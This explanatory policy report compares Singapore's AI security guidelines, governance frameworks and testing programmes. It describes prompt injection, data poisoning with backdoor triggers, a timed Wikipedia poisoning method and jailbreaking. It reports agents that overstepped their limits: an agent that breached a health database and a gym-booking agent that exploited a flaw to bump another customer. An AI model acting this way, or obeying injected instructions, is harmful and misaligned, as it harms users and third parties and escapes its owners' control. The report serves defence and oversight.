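# How Singapore divides AI security, governance and safety: CSA's guidelines, IMDA's frameworks, AI Verify and the Digital Trust Centre

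## The agencies and their powers

Singapore has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). It relies on existing statutes, voluntary guidance and testing, and several public bodies share the work. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) advises organisations on protecting AI systems from attack. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which develops and regulates the telecoms and media sectors, writes the frameworks for AI governance, meaning the responsibilities and checks an organisation sets up for its use of AI. IMDA's subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, maintains software for testing AI systems. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University serves as the national AI Safety Institute.

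The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) links these bodies. IMDA is one of its agencies. CSA belongs to the Prime Minister's Office but is managed by MDDI, according to a statement of 30 June (CSA, 2026). The minister, Josephine Teo, is also minister-in-charge of cybersecurity, so she is accountable for both the security of AI systems and how they behave. The Digital Trust Centre sits in a university and is connected to the ministry through IMDA, its partner in the safety institute's work.

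| Body | Mandate | Main output on AI | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDDI | Digital policy, including AI and cybersecurity | Policy and proposals for legislation | Parliament and the agencies |
| CSA | National cybersecurity | Guidelines on securing AI systems | Organisations that adopt or run AI; owners of critical infrastructure |
| IMDA | Telecoms, media and AI governance | Model AI Governance Framework | Organisations that develop or deploy AI |
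| AI Verify Foundation | AI testing | Open-source testing tools; accreditation of testing firms | Developers, deployers and testing firms |
| Digital Trust Centre | AI safety research, as the AI Safety Institute | Research and model testing | Government, researchers and partner institutes abroad |

The Government Technology Agency (GovTech) builds the state's digital systems. Sector regulators, such as the Monetary Authority of Singapore in finance, issue AI guidance for their own industries.

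### Security and safety

AI security means protecting an AI system, its data and its surroundings from deliberate attack or unauthorised access. AI safety means preventing harm from the system's own behaviour, whether or not anyone attacks it.

Suppose a clinic runs a chatbot that can look up patient records. If an attacker sends it a document with hidden instructions, and the chatbot follows them as if they came from the clinic and sends the records out, that is a security failure. The same chatbot might also recommend a dangerous dose of a drug to a patient who asks about a headache. This is a safety failure, because nobody has tampered with the chatbot.

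The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The clinic can prevent much of the leak by restricting which records the chatbot can access and by screening the documents it takes in. Neither measure improves the medical advice, so the clinic also has to test the chatbot's answers and decide which ones a doctor must check.

Ministers do not always sort the risks this way. *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach* (Chee, 2026) reports social media posts of 2 October in which Teo treated criminals' use of AI as one problem and the growing autonomy of AI as another. The second problem included both systems that misunderstand their instructions and systems that are misled by malicious information. Teo's example was an online shopping agent that a malicious website tricks into buying unwanted goods or leaking personal details. Under the definitions above,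 that is a security case because somebody attacked the agent. But the protections Teo recommended, monitoring what agents do and requiring human approval for high-risk tasks, come from IMDA's governance framework.

### Guidance and legal duties

CSA's Guidelines on Securing AI Systems and their Companion Guide of practical controls are for "system owners", the organisations that adopt or run AI. CSA describes the contents as recommendations. A company does not break the law merely by ignoring them or IMDA's Model Framework.

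Other laws still apply to AI. MDDI (2025) told Parliament in October 2025 that broad statutes already cover many AI risks, and named the Personal Data Protection Act, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act. The clinic whose chatbot leaked records could therefore face questions under data protection law, whether or not it had followed CSA's advice. In a written reply of 7 July 2026, MDDI (2026) added that police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act to disrupt scams that rely on AI, and that Parliament has amended election law to stop the misuse of digitally generated or manipulated content showing candidates. Of MDDI's examples, the election amendment is the closest to a law specifically about AI, and it covers only one use. For health care, MDDI pointed to guidelines that the Ministry of Health had updated.

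CSA's legal powers come from the Cybersecurity Act 2018, which was not written with AI in mind. The Act applies to critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind essential services such as energy, water, banking, health care and transport. CSA's chief executive, David Koh, is also the Commissioner of Cybersecurity, and in that role he can designate a system as critical. Its owner must then report incidents, arrange regular audits and risk assessments, and follow any directions the Commissioner issues.

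In May 2026, Koh took a softer approach and wrote an open letter to all these owners about frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. He warned that AI was advancing fast enough to undermine the assumptions behind their controls and incident response, and he asked senior leaders to oversee the matter directly. Tan Kiat How, senior minister of state at MDDI, likewise told Parliament on 5 May that boards and chief executives had to attend to it and that organisations should "get the fundamentals right, and do so quickly". The Online Citizen reported these remarks under the title *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate* (2026), which overstates the letter's legal force. CSA calls the letter's contents recommendations and says it will help owners carry them out, although Koh's power to issue directions gives them added weight.

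CSA requires every owner of critical information infrastructure to hold the Cyber Trust mark, its certification of an organisation's cybersecurity practices, by the end of 2027. The Act regulates only the designated systems, while the mark also covers the wider business around them, including office networks through which an intruder might reach a control system.

In 2025 CSA added mandatory cloud and AI security requirements to the Cyber Trust mark and to Cyber Essentials, its more basic certification. Critical infrastructure operators that must obtain the mark, such as banks or power companies, will therefore have to meet CSA's certification requirements on AI security, even without an AI law. Certification remains optional for ordinary retailers. More than 800 organisations had at least one Cyber Essentials certification by early 2026.

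### Defending against attacks made with AI

Koh's letter was about attackers who use AI, so it would be relevant even to a water utility that had never installed an AI system. CSA defends the country against such attackers and also works to protect AI systems from attack. These are different tasks, although speeches often conflate them.

The official case for urgency is that AI speeds up attacks. CSA expects AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps with limited human intervention, to automate much of an attack and do in hours what once took days. It cited Mythos, an Anthropic model that can help find software flaws and write code to exploit them faster. It also cited attackers' misuse of OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, to break into software development pipelines. In *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at STACK x Cybersecurity Conference*, Tan Kiat How (2026) said that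 Mythos did not yet create fundamentally new classes of attack, but that the time available to patch a flaw might shrink from days to minutes. He also said that owners of old or specialised systems could no longer count on attackers lacking the rare skills needed to break in.

CSA's figures for 2025 do not by themselves show this acceleration. Reported phishing attempts fell by 21%, from about 6,100 to 4,800, even as AI made convincing lures cheaper to produce. Ransomware reports rose slightly, from 159 to 165. The number of infected machines and other infrastructure that CSA detected rose by 142% to 284,300, but the agency attributed this mainly to persistent malicious infrastructure and better detection. These counts end before Mythos appeared in 2026, and some incidents go unreported. The argument for acting early therefore rests more on what the newest models can do than on damage already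 recorded in Singapore.

Most of the concrete measures in the Cybersecurity Strategy of 13 October 2026 belong to this defensive task. K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, launched it with a call to find weaknesses before adversaries do and to act at national scale. The government will strengthen CSA's National Cybersecurity Command Centre, which dates from 2024, to detect sophisticated threats earlier and coordinate the response to major incidents. It also expects to introduce a protective domain name service in 2027 to block connections to known malware and phishing sites, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). The government plans to use the "best available" AI models for defence, according to CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026).

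The launch announcements gave less detail on securing AI systems themselves. The summary in CSA's *Press Releases* lists preparation for AI and quantum risks as one of six priorities, alongside critical infrastructure, the wider digital ecosystem, partnerships, capabilities and the workforce. CSA addressed the subject more specifically at the same week's conference, where it and Google brought together policymakers, infrastructure leaders and AI safety experts for a tabletop exercise. Participants examined the risks of autonomous agents and discussed system-level safeguards.

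### What ministers told Parliament in October 2026

In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health database. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and alerted the Australian authorities only weeks later. By October, at least three members of Singapore's Parliament had filed questions on how the country was managing such risks, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026).

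Teo replied in writing on 6 October that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. The ministry argued that safeguards must grow as AI becomes more able to act for people, and that the government has to be clear about what AI may do and keep humans accountable "where it matters". Teo also said that no government agency had received a report of a cyberattack on its systems by an unsupervised AI agent. This is limited reassurance, because in the Australian case the authorities also had no report for months after the breach.

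Tan Kiat How, who took supplementary questions the next day, made most of the case for holding back. He called the risks of agents "extensions of existing challenges". He said that existing risk-management processes, incident reporting rules and the principle of human accountability already applied to them, and that long-standing work on data protection and cybersecurity also protected the systems that agents interact with. The government was reviewing how to strengthen these frameworks for more autonomous systems. Elysia Tan (2026) reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* that sector regulators were already working with critical infrastructure operators to assess what safeguards they needed, "whether voluntary or not". Tan Kiat How urged private companies to take appropriate care when deploying agents.

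Alex Yam, a member of the governing party, asked whether AI developers had to notify the Singapore authorities promptly of an incident. In AsiaOne's account, Tan Kiat How cited no such duty, though he welcomed companies taking responsibility and fixing problems quickly. He said malicious actors can adapt publicly available models, so Singapore "cannot just wait" for others to say that they are hacking it, and its organisations have to protect themselves. He added that the government would keep reviewing the incident reporting rules.

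The argument holds for criminals, who would not file a report under any law. It is weaker for an accident like the Australian one, where the developer knew of the breach before the victim did and a duty to notify could have saved weeks. Shanmugam came close to conceding this outside Parliament a week later. After meeting OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and other companies, he said that Singapore's main request was for immediate transparency about what had happened and early warning of incidents. Singapore has not yet made this a requirement. In September, it also joined the European Union and 19 other countries in calling for stronger safeguards on frontier models.

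Earlier in the year, the ministry had set out its general reasons for starting with guidance. In May the opposition member Sylvia Lim asked what would turn IMDA's voluntary framework for agents into enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) named no trigger, replying that uses of agents and the appropriate safeguards were still evolving, and that it would monitor practice with the sector regulators and adjust the framework. In July Alex Yeo asked for the thresholds at which a high-risk use would warrant regulation. The ministry instead listed considerations: how an organisation deploys the technology, what kind of harm could follow, and whether existing measures deal with that harm. It also defended guidelines on the grounds that regulators can learn from how an industry applies them before deciding on later policy.

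This approach has considerable merit while the technology is changing so quickly, because a statute that fixed today's controls for agents could soon require the wrong ones. But organisations and the public cannot tell from the ministry's answers what evidence would be enough to make a voluntary safeguard compulsory. The reported October exchanges also included no date for completing the study of high-risk uses.

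In the next month's debate, on 4 November, Tin Pei Ling, another member, proposed a national registry through which anyone dealing with an AI agent could verify its identity and what it was authorised to do. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports that Jasmin Lau, also a senior minister of state at MDDI, supported the aim. Lau said the government would first work with industry and build on emerging standards, then assess whether Singapore needed a registry.

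## What the security guidelines and the governance frameworks ask for

On 15 October 2024, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) published its main guidance on protecting AI systems, the 19-page *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems*, along with a Companion Guide. The guidelines give system owners principles for each stage of a system's life. Less than five months earlier, IMDA had issued a framework for generative AI that covers nine subjects, including security.

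### Threats to an AI system

CSA treats AI as a type of software, so the Guidelines include some threats that any IT system faces, which CSA calls classical risks. An intruder may get in through a flaw in the underlying infrastructure or through a supplier's component, such as a ready-made model or a software library. An attacker can also flood a cloud service with traffic until it stops working, which disables whatever depends on it.

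Other attacks exploit the way a model learns from data or responds to inputs. The general name for them is adversarial machine learning, and CSA describes four kinds:

- Data poisoning. The attacker slips malicious or corrupted data into the training set. One version plants a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until it meets a certain trigger.
- Evasion. The attacker leaves the trained model alone and crafts an input that it will misread, such as a fraudulent invoice altered just enough to pass a fraud detector.
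- Inference. The attacker probes the model for confidential information. The attacker might, for example, work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data.
- Extraction. The attacker sends the model many queries, collects the answers and uses them to build a copy that behaves similarly.

These apply to a fraud detector or an image classifier as much as to a chatbot. The Guidelines cover prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack in the clinic example, in less detail. The main text mentions only "input manipulation attacks" on language models and the general danger of crafted inputs. The term "prompt injection" appears in an annex, in a table from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI. The table lists it under four goals: getting into a system, staying there, gaining further privileges and evading defences.

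An owner whose main AI system is a chatbot therefore also needs the Companion Guide. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, section 2.2.2 of the guide covers prompt injection, data leakage and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions).

### Risk assessment and the five stages

CSA prescribes no fixed set of controls, because organisations use AI in such different ways. It recommends four steps instead:

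1. Assess the security risks to the AI system, using either best practice or the organisation's existing risk process.
2. Rank them by level of risk, impact and the resources available.
3. Choose controls, for instance from the Companion Guide, and put them in place.
4. Judge the risk that remains, and either accept it or reduce it further.

The clinic would probably rank a leak of patient records above an outage. It might then limit the chatbot to the logged-in patient's record and decide whether to accept the remaining chance of a leak.

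Most of this is ordinary cybersecurity practice, and CSA refers owners to guides on threat modelling and risk assessment that it wrote for other systems. The main change for AI is that CSA advises owners to consider repeating the risk assessment more often than for conventional software, though it doesn't suggest an interval, because a model learns its behaviour from data instead of following explicit rules.

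Security controls should cover the AI system's whole life cycle, because hardening only the model would leave the rest of the system exposed. CSA makes 14 recommendations across the five stages of that life cycle.

At the planning and design stage, organisations should train everyone involved, including senior leaders, in AI security risks, and model the threats to the proposed system.

The most technical advice is for the development stage. Owners should check the supply chain, because a downloaded model can carry malware encoded in its parameters (the numbers set during training). They can ask for a software bill of materials (a list of a product's components), inspect code or consult databases of known flaws. They should also weigh security when choosing a model, restrict access to the development environment, and keep track of prompts, logs, models and data. Owners that rent a system,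 such as a clinic using a vendor's chatbot, can do little of this directly, but they can act on CSA's advice to make sure that suppliers follow security policies and recognised standards.

For deployment, CSA recommends securing the infrastructure, planning how to respond to incidents, and releasing a system only after "appropriate and effective security checks and evaluation". The Guidelines do not specify what those checks are.

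Once the system is in operation, owners should monitor its inputs and outputs. CSA suggests that owners log inputs themselves, since an outside provider may choose not to for privacy reasons. The log helps investigators after an attack, but the clinic's log would be full of patients' questions and would itself need protection. Owners should check outputs for anomalies that may point to an intrusion or to data drift, in which live data gradually diverge from the training data. Owners should also review the risks of each update and give users a way to report possible vulnerabilities.

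When a system is retired, its owner should securely dispose of both the data and the models, because someone may still be able to recover confidential information from a model after the training files are deleted.

### The Companion Guide and its sources

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024) describes the Companion Guide as a collection of measures from industry and academia. CSA worked on it with AI and cybersecurity practitioners and intends to keep updating it. In the consultation draft, owners start with the risk assessment and then pick relevant measures from a checklist for each of the five stages, as lawyers at Baker McKenzie explained in Global Compliance News (2024). The checklist breaks broad instructions such as "secure the supply chain" into measures that a project team can consider one by one. Worked examples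 show how the controls might apply to actual systems.

The annexes cover testing in more detail. *AI Security Simplified*, an account by the consultancy Tsaaro, describes three approaches. A white-box tester has full access to the code and internal logic, a grey-box tester has partial access, and a black-box tester works only with inputs and outputs. The clinic could probably run only black-box tests on a rented chatbot.

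Tsaaro also lists ways to make a model harder to fool. Developers can include adversarial examples in its training, combine several models so that an attacker has to get past all of them, or train a "student" model on the graded outputs of a "teacher" model. They can also use explainability methods, which show why a model made a prediction and may reveal a weakness. These are mostly tasks for whoever builds the model, although CSA wrote the guidance for organisations that adopt AI.

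Much of the material comes from abroad. In the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), the agency named these main sources:

- guidelines on secure AI development from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
- the Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
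- MITRE ATLAS
- a top-ten list of machine learning security risks from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of software security specialists

The Guidelines also refer readers to NIST's classification of adversarial attacks and to OWASP's separate list for language models. Using existing sources is convenient for companies that work in several countries, because their security teams may already use ATLAS or OWASP. The UK Government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, in turn, cites both CSA documents.

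Unlike the British and American guidelines, CSA's are written for system owners and set AI safety aside. The British and American guidelines are for providers of AI systems, including those that build on other companies' tools, and present cybersecurity as a precondition of AI safety, according to a summary of CISA and NCSC's *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development*. CSA received 28 submissions on its draft between July and September 2024, from technology companies, cybersecurity firms and professional associations. It said the submissions helped it give clearer advice and align the documents with international standards.

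### What the Guidelines leave out

The scope statement limits the Guidelines to "the cybersecurity risks to AI systems". CSA then lists what it does not seek to address:

- AI safety
- other common considerations such as fairness, transparency or inclusion
- "cybersecurity risks introduced by AI systems"
- the misuse of AI in cyberattacks (AI-enabled malware), in misinformation and disinformation, and in scams (deepfakes)

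For the first three, CSA concedes that "some of the recommended actions may overlap".

The exclusion of misuse is easy to apply, but the exclusion of risks introduced by AI systems is harder. CSA warns elsewhere in the Guidelines that adopting AI can introduce cybersecurity risks to an organisation's other systems and give attackers a new way into them. When a hidden instruction makes the clinic's chatbot send out patient records, the attack on the chatbot is also a risk that the chatbot has introduced to the records database. Limiting the chatbot's access reduces both risks. CSA may have meant to exclude cases such as a coding assistant that writes insecure software without being attacked, but it gives no example.

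The overlap with safety is easier to find. CSA wants output monitoring to alert owners to problems "whether caused by adversarial attacks or otherwise", and its advice on incident plans mentions malfunctioning chatbots. CSA excludes fairness and transparency from the Guidelines, but the Companion Guide's testing tools include a class for assessing both, according to Tsaaro.

Still, these measures mostly help an owner notice changes. If the clinic's chatbot has recommended the same dangerous dose since its first day, monitoring for unusual behaviour may miss it. The Guidelines offer no method for testing whether the chatbot's answers are correct.

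### IMDA's Model Framework

Singapore released its first Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and updated it in 2020. Both editions set out good practice for developing and deploying what IMDA now calls traditional AI, meaning models that make predictions from historical data, such as a decision tree that scores loan applications.

Generative AI made some of the old problems worse, including bias and misuse, and added others, such as hallucination (false information that a model presents as fact) and copyright infringement. IMDA set out these concerns in a discussion paper in June 2023 with its AI Verify Foundation and the company Aicadium. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) followed on 30 May 2024. It extends the 2020 principles to the new models and has nine dimensions:

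- Accountability: dividing responsibility among model developers, application deployers and cloud providers, with indemnities or insurance for what falls between them.
- Data: improving the quality of training data and clarifying the rules on personal and copyrighted material.
- Trusted development and deployment: following safety practices and disclosing them in a form similar to a food label.
- Incident reporting: telling the right people when something goes wrong, and fixing it.
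- Testing and assurance: having outsiders check a system against common standards.
- Security: dealing with new kinds of attack on models.
- Content provenance: showing where content came from, for example through digital watermarks.
- Safety and alignment research: improving methods for keeping models in line with human intentions and values.
- AI for public good: widening access, training workers and limiting the environmental cost.

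This is a much wider range than CSA's, and IMDA wrote partly for other governments and the research community. A company could not carry out some of IMDA's proposals, such as the suggestion that policymakers define the level of risk above which a model needs extra oversight. The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that an edition for AI agents came out on 22 January 2026.

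### Security, incidents and testing in the 2024 edition

In the security dimension, IMDA separates familiar software problems, which existing methods can handle, from new attacks on the model itself. For the new attacks, it wants to adapt security-by-design, which means building protection into every phase of development.

It gives two reasons why the usual methods need changing. First, firewalls and similar tools restrict how machines communicate and match traffic against set filters. They do poorly when the input is a long conversation, a block of source code or an image, because a harmful request may look much like a harmless one. Second, generative models are probabilistic, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and a single successful test is weak evidence that a safeguard works.

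*Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* names two types of tool that developers might build in response. Input filters would detect unsafe prompts and block malicious code, and would be adjusted to the risks of each field. New forensic tools would help investigators find and extract malicious code hidden inside a model. IMDA also recommends MITRE ATLAS for risk assessment. The chapter has no checklist and gives little detail on how an organisation should set up or test an input filter.

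IMDA borrows its approach to incidents directly from cybersecurity. Software companies often invite independent researchers to look for flaws, sometimes for a reward. The company typically has 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it and crediting the finder. IMDA proposes that AI developers accept reports of safety vulnerabilities in the same way. A researcher who found a reliable way to get dangerous medical advice from a chatbot could report it even if there had been no attack or data breach.

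An organisation needs an internal process for reporting incidents. Depending on an incident's impact and how far AI was involved, it may also have to tell the public and the government. IMDA calls it "key" to define a severe AI incident or set a threshold for formal reports, but it does neither. As a reference point, it describes the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them. In October 2026, Alex Yam asked whether developers had to notify Singapore's authorities, a question IMDA had left open more than two years earlier.

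The testing and assurance dimension covers outside checks, which IMDA compares to financial audits. It addresses how to test and who should do it. Testers first need common benchmarks and software, which bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization could later turn into formal standards. Testers also need to be independent and competent, and IMDA expected an accreditation scheme to ensure this eventually. IMDA proposes robustness and fairness as the starting baseline. It uses "robustness" to include how a model performs under adversarial conditions, so the baseline also covers some aspects of security.

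IMDA partly acknowledges a weakness in its approach to outside testing. It expects outside testers to use the same benchmarks and evaluations as developers in the near term, but in its chapter on development it says that today's benchmarking and red teaming (having people play the attacker) fall far short of a robust assessment. An independent tester can stop a company from judging its own work too leniently, but doesn't make the tests themselves any better.

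### How the two sets compare

| | CSA's Guidelines and Companion Guide | IMDA's generative AI edition |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | System owners that have adopted AI or are considering it | Developers, deployers and cloud providers, as well as policymakers, researchers and the public |
| Risks covered | Attacks on AI systems of any type and on the IT around them | Harmful or false output, attacks on generative models, disputes over data and copyright, misinformation |
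| Stage of the lifecycle | All five stages, from planning to disposal | Mainly development, evaluation and deployment, with reporting after incidents |
| Level of detail | 14 recommendations, plus checklists, test methods and worked examples | Broad proposals under nine headings, with few specific controls |

CSA's documents can be read as the detailed version of IMDA's security dimension. Both agencies distinguish ordinary software flaws from attacks on the model, want protection built in from the start, and recommend ATLAS. CSA also gives the stage-by-stage advice that IMDA's chapter lacks.

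The texts do not show that the agencies designed them to fit together. CSA never mentions IMDA, AI Verify or the Model Framework in the Guidelines, even where it says that security measures will complement whatever owners do about safety, fairness and transparency. IMDA's security chapter does not mention CSA either, though it could not have cited the Guidelines, because CSA released the draft two months later. The similarities may come more from shared foreign sources than from a common plan.

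The two also differ on remedies. IMDA wants filters that stop a malicious prompt before it reaches the model, while CSA recommends logging prompts, which mostly helps after an attack. To deal with malicious code inside a model, IMDA proposes forensic tools that can find it, some of which still have to be developed, while CSA recommends checking suppliers and components before using them. An organisation could sensibly do all of this, but it would have to combine the advice itself.

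IMDA also raises two security points outside its security chapter, which a comparison of only the two security texts would miss. The data chapter describes how an attacker who knew when a developer would copy Wikipedia could insert false text just beforehand, so that the text would enter the training set even if editors soon removed it. The accountability chapter suggests that companies using openly available models download them from reputable platforms to avoid tampered copies.

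CSA's and IMDA's recommendations overlap most clearly in three areas. Both agencies recommend procedures for handling incidents, with CSA concentrating on response and repair and IMDA on whom to notify. Both recommend monitoring a system after release, CSA for anomalies and IMDA for malfunctions that users have not yet noticed. Both also want checks before release, but CSA wants security checks by or for the system's owner, while IMDA wants a wider set of safety evaluations, including some by outside testers.

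The clinic has little reason to keep these procedures separate. If its chatbot gives a patient someone else's test results, staff will not know at first whether an attacker caused it or the system failed. They need one incident plan that covers containing the leak, finding the cause and deciding whom to tell. Checks before release are easier to divide, since a specialist can try to break into the chatbot while a doctor reviews its advice on doses. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), CSA's Addendum on agents, keeps the 2024 documents as the base, so owners still have to connect these procedures for their other AI systems.

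## How AI systems are tested: AI Verify and the AI Safety Institute

IMDA's 2024 framework called for outside testers who use common benchmarks and software. Much of that software comes from the AI Verify Foundation, whose oldest tool came out about six months before ChatGPT.

### The AI Verify toolkit

IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission launched AI Verify as a trial version in May 2022 and made it open source in June 2023. It consists of a testing framework, which lists principles and their corresponding checks, and a software toolkit, which runs tests and compiles the results. The toolkit was made for traditional AI. At first it handled supervised learning models, which are trained on labelled examples, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023).

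Users begin with the report they want and work backwards, as the AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* explains:

1. The user picks a report template or designs a report page by page. This choice determines which tests and checks the user has to complete.
2. The user uploads the trained model as a file, along with the data and settings that each test needs.
3. The toolkit runs the technical tests, all of them black-box.
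4. Staff work through checklists about how the organisation developed the system and how it manages it.
5. The toolkit puts the test results and checklist answers into one report.

The technical tests in the standard templates cover three of the framework's 11 principles: fairness, explainability and robustness. To test a loan-scoring model for fairness, a bank might supply the model, a set of past applications and the characteristic to compare, such as sex. The results could show whether the model wrongly rejects more women than men.

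Testing for the other eight principles, including safety, security and accountability, relies on process checks. For each check, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* gives a process to follow and the evidence that would show the organisation followed it. Under transparency, for example, a company should write an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document.

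Security has 14 of these checks. A company can therefore complete the security part of its report without anyone trying to break into the system. The robustness test comes closest to a simulated attack, because a robust model should withstand inputs altered to fool it. The test does not show whether an intruder could steal the training data or tamper with a supplier's component.

The finished report summarises how well the system meets the principles. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report*, a document counts as an AI Verify report only if the toolkit generated it and nobody has modified it. This rule guards against edited scores, but the company still answers the checklist itself unless it brings in an outside assessor.

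In May 2025 the foundation extended the framework to generative AI. It now lists 106 checks, while the toolkit's documentation lists 85, probably because the documentation describes an earlier version.

### Project Moonshot and the starter kits

A company that rents a language model usually has no model file to upload. The foundation offers another open-source tool, Project Moonshot, for language models and the applications built on them (AI Verify Foundation, 2024). Moonshot measures a model's capability and safety with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a method for scoring the answers. It also automates red teaming by sending hostile prompts and flagging unintended outputs. It puts the results into a standardised report.

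Moonshot connects to a running application. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* shows how the user selects the application, enters an access key and chooses a risk to test, such as data disclosure. The clinic in the earlier examples could test its rented chatbot this way if the vendor gave it a key.

The clinic would still have to decide what to test. In January 2026 IMDA released version 1.0 of a voluntary guide to help with this, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (an LLM is a large language model). Companies can use its tests for five risks to check whether an application meets a baseline before it goes live. The guide also advises on how much testing an application needs and what score is good enough.

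An earlier version of the kit covered four risks, which the AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The list includes both safety and security risks, and data disclosure can be either. CSA and GovTech contributed to the kit, drawing on tests they had run for government agencies. On security, the kit goes further than AI Verify's process checks because the company has to try hostile prompts on its own application.

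On 14 October 2026 IMDA launched a second kit, for agents. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), it has four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting the agent.

The logs are important because an agent can get the right result in the wrong way. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described an agent in Australia that was supposed to book a gym class and used a flaw in the gym's software to bump another customer off the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the user got a place might have passed it. With the new kit, testers also check which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, what it decided along the way, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*).

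IMDA consulted more than 20 companies on the kit, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies know how agents fail in practice, but they also sell agents and have an interest in tests their products can pass. CSA's guidance on agents has its own control for security testing, so an owner who follows guidance from both agencies has two sets of tests to coordinate.

### Pilot, sandbox and accreditation

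IMDA and the foundation tried out independent testing before they began accrediting testers. In February 2025 they launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired organisations already using generative AI with specialist testing firms. More than 30 companies took part.

The pilot focused on whole applications because most existing work tested only the underlying model. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives two reasons why testing the model is not enough. First, hospitals, airports and banks connect a model to their own data, processes and older systems, and each connection is another place where something can fail. Second, the acceptable level of error depends on the use, and is lower for a clinical tool than for a customer service chatbot.

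Participants wanted more shared knowledge about testing, industry standards for what to test and how, accreditation of testers, and more automation. The AI Verify Foundation called the draft starter kit a first step towards some of these.

The Global AI Assurance Sandbox continued the pilot's work. To enter, an application had to add to what the foundation and IMDA already knew. In July 2025, it could do so by involving an agent, a risk such as inappropriate data disclosure, or an industry that the pilot had not covered. AI Verify Foundation also required that testing firms be able to distinguish a test of the model from a test of the application. IMDA later used lessons from the sandbox in its kit for agents.

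Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026, and on 14 October Ng named the first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The foundation assesses each firm's technical competence, track record, finances and capacity to do the work. It charges no fee, and accreditation lasts one year.

Accreditation covers only the kinds of test that a firm has shown it can carry out. It does not certify that the systems the firm tests are safe. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* also warns clients that an assessment does not cover:

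- emergent risks
- differences in how a system is deployed
- risks from integration with third-party systems
- changes made after the test

If the clinic's vendor switched to a new model a month after the test, the clinic's report would cover only the old one. The exclusion of third-party integration is harder to justify, because the pilot had drawn attention to failures that can arise when a model connects to other systems, and agents do much of their work through such connections.

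### The Digital Trust Centre as AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute grew out of the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre with a broader purpose. Teo announced the centre in June 2022, and it would develop "trust technologies" such as methods for analysing data while keeping it private, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Singapore Grows Trust in the Digital Environment* (2022). IMDA and the National Research Foundation funded it with S$50 million from 1 October 2022, and it opened at Nanyang Technological University a month later.

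IMDA designated the Digital Trust Centre as Singapore's AI Safety Institute on 22 May 2024 (NTU, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute*, 2024). The centre's *About Us* describes the S$50 million as a five-year investment. The money also supports privacy technology, projects with companies and the training of researchers, so it is not a dedicated AI safety budget.

IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists four research areas for the institute: testing and evaluation, safe design and deployment, content assurance (dealing with the risks of AI-generated material), and governance. Some of the research is close to security. The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* describes a project in which researchers use language models to attack other language models to make them more robust.

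IMDA is the government agency in overall charge of the institute. It develops baseline policy and represents the institute to other governments and their safety institutes, while the centre leads the technical work in partnership with IMDA, according to Singapore AISI's *About Us*. The institute does not list a role for CSA.

This arrangement helps research reach companies quickly, as it did when the institute contributed to the kit for agents. But IMDA also writes the governance frameworks and owns the foundation that makes the testing tools. An institute that IMDA oversees and partly funds may find it awkward to say that those tools don't work well.

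### Joint tests with other countries

The institute does much of its testing with partners abroad, mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI safety bodies. Three reports cover the main joint tests: *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) and *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026).

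| | Multilingual test | Network's test of agents | Data leakage test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Vij and colleagues | Seah and colleagues | Baek and colleagues |
| Singapore's role | Led the exercise | Led the strand on data leakage and fraud | Equal partner with South Korea |
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models | Three unnamed models |
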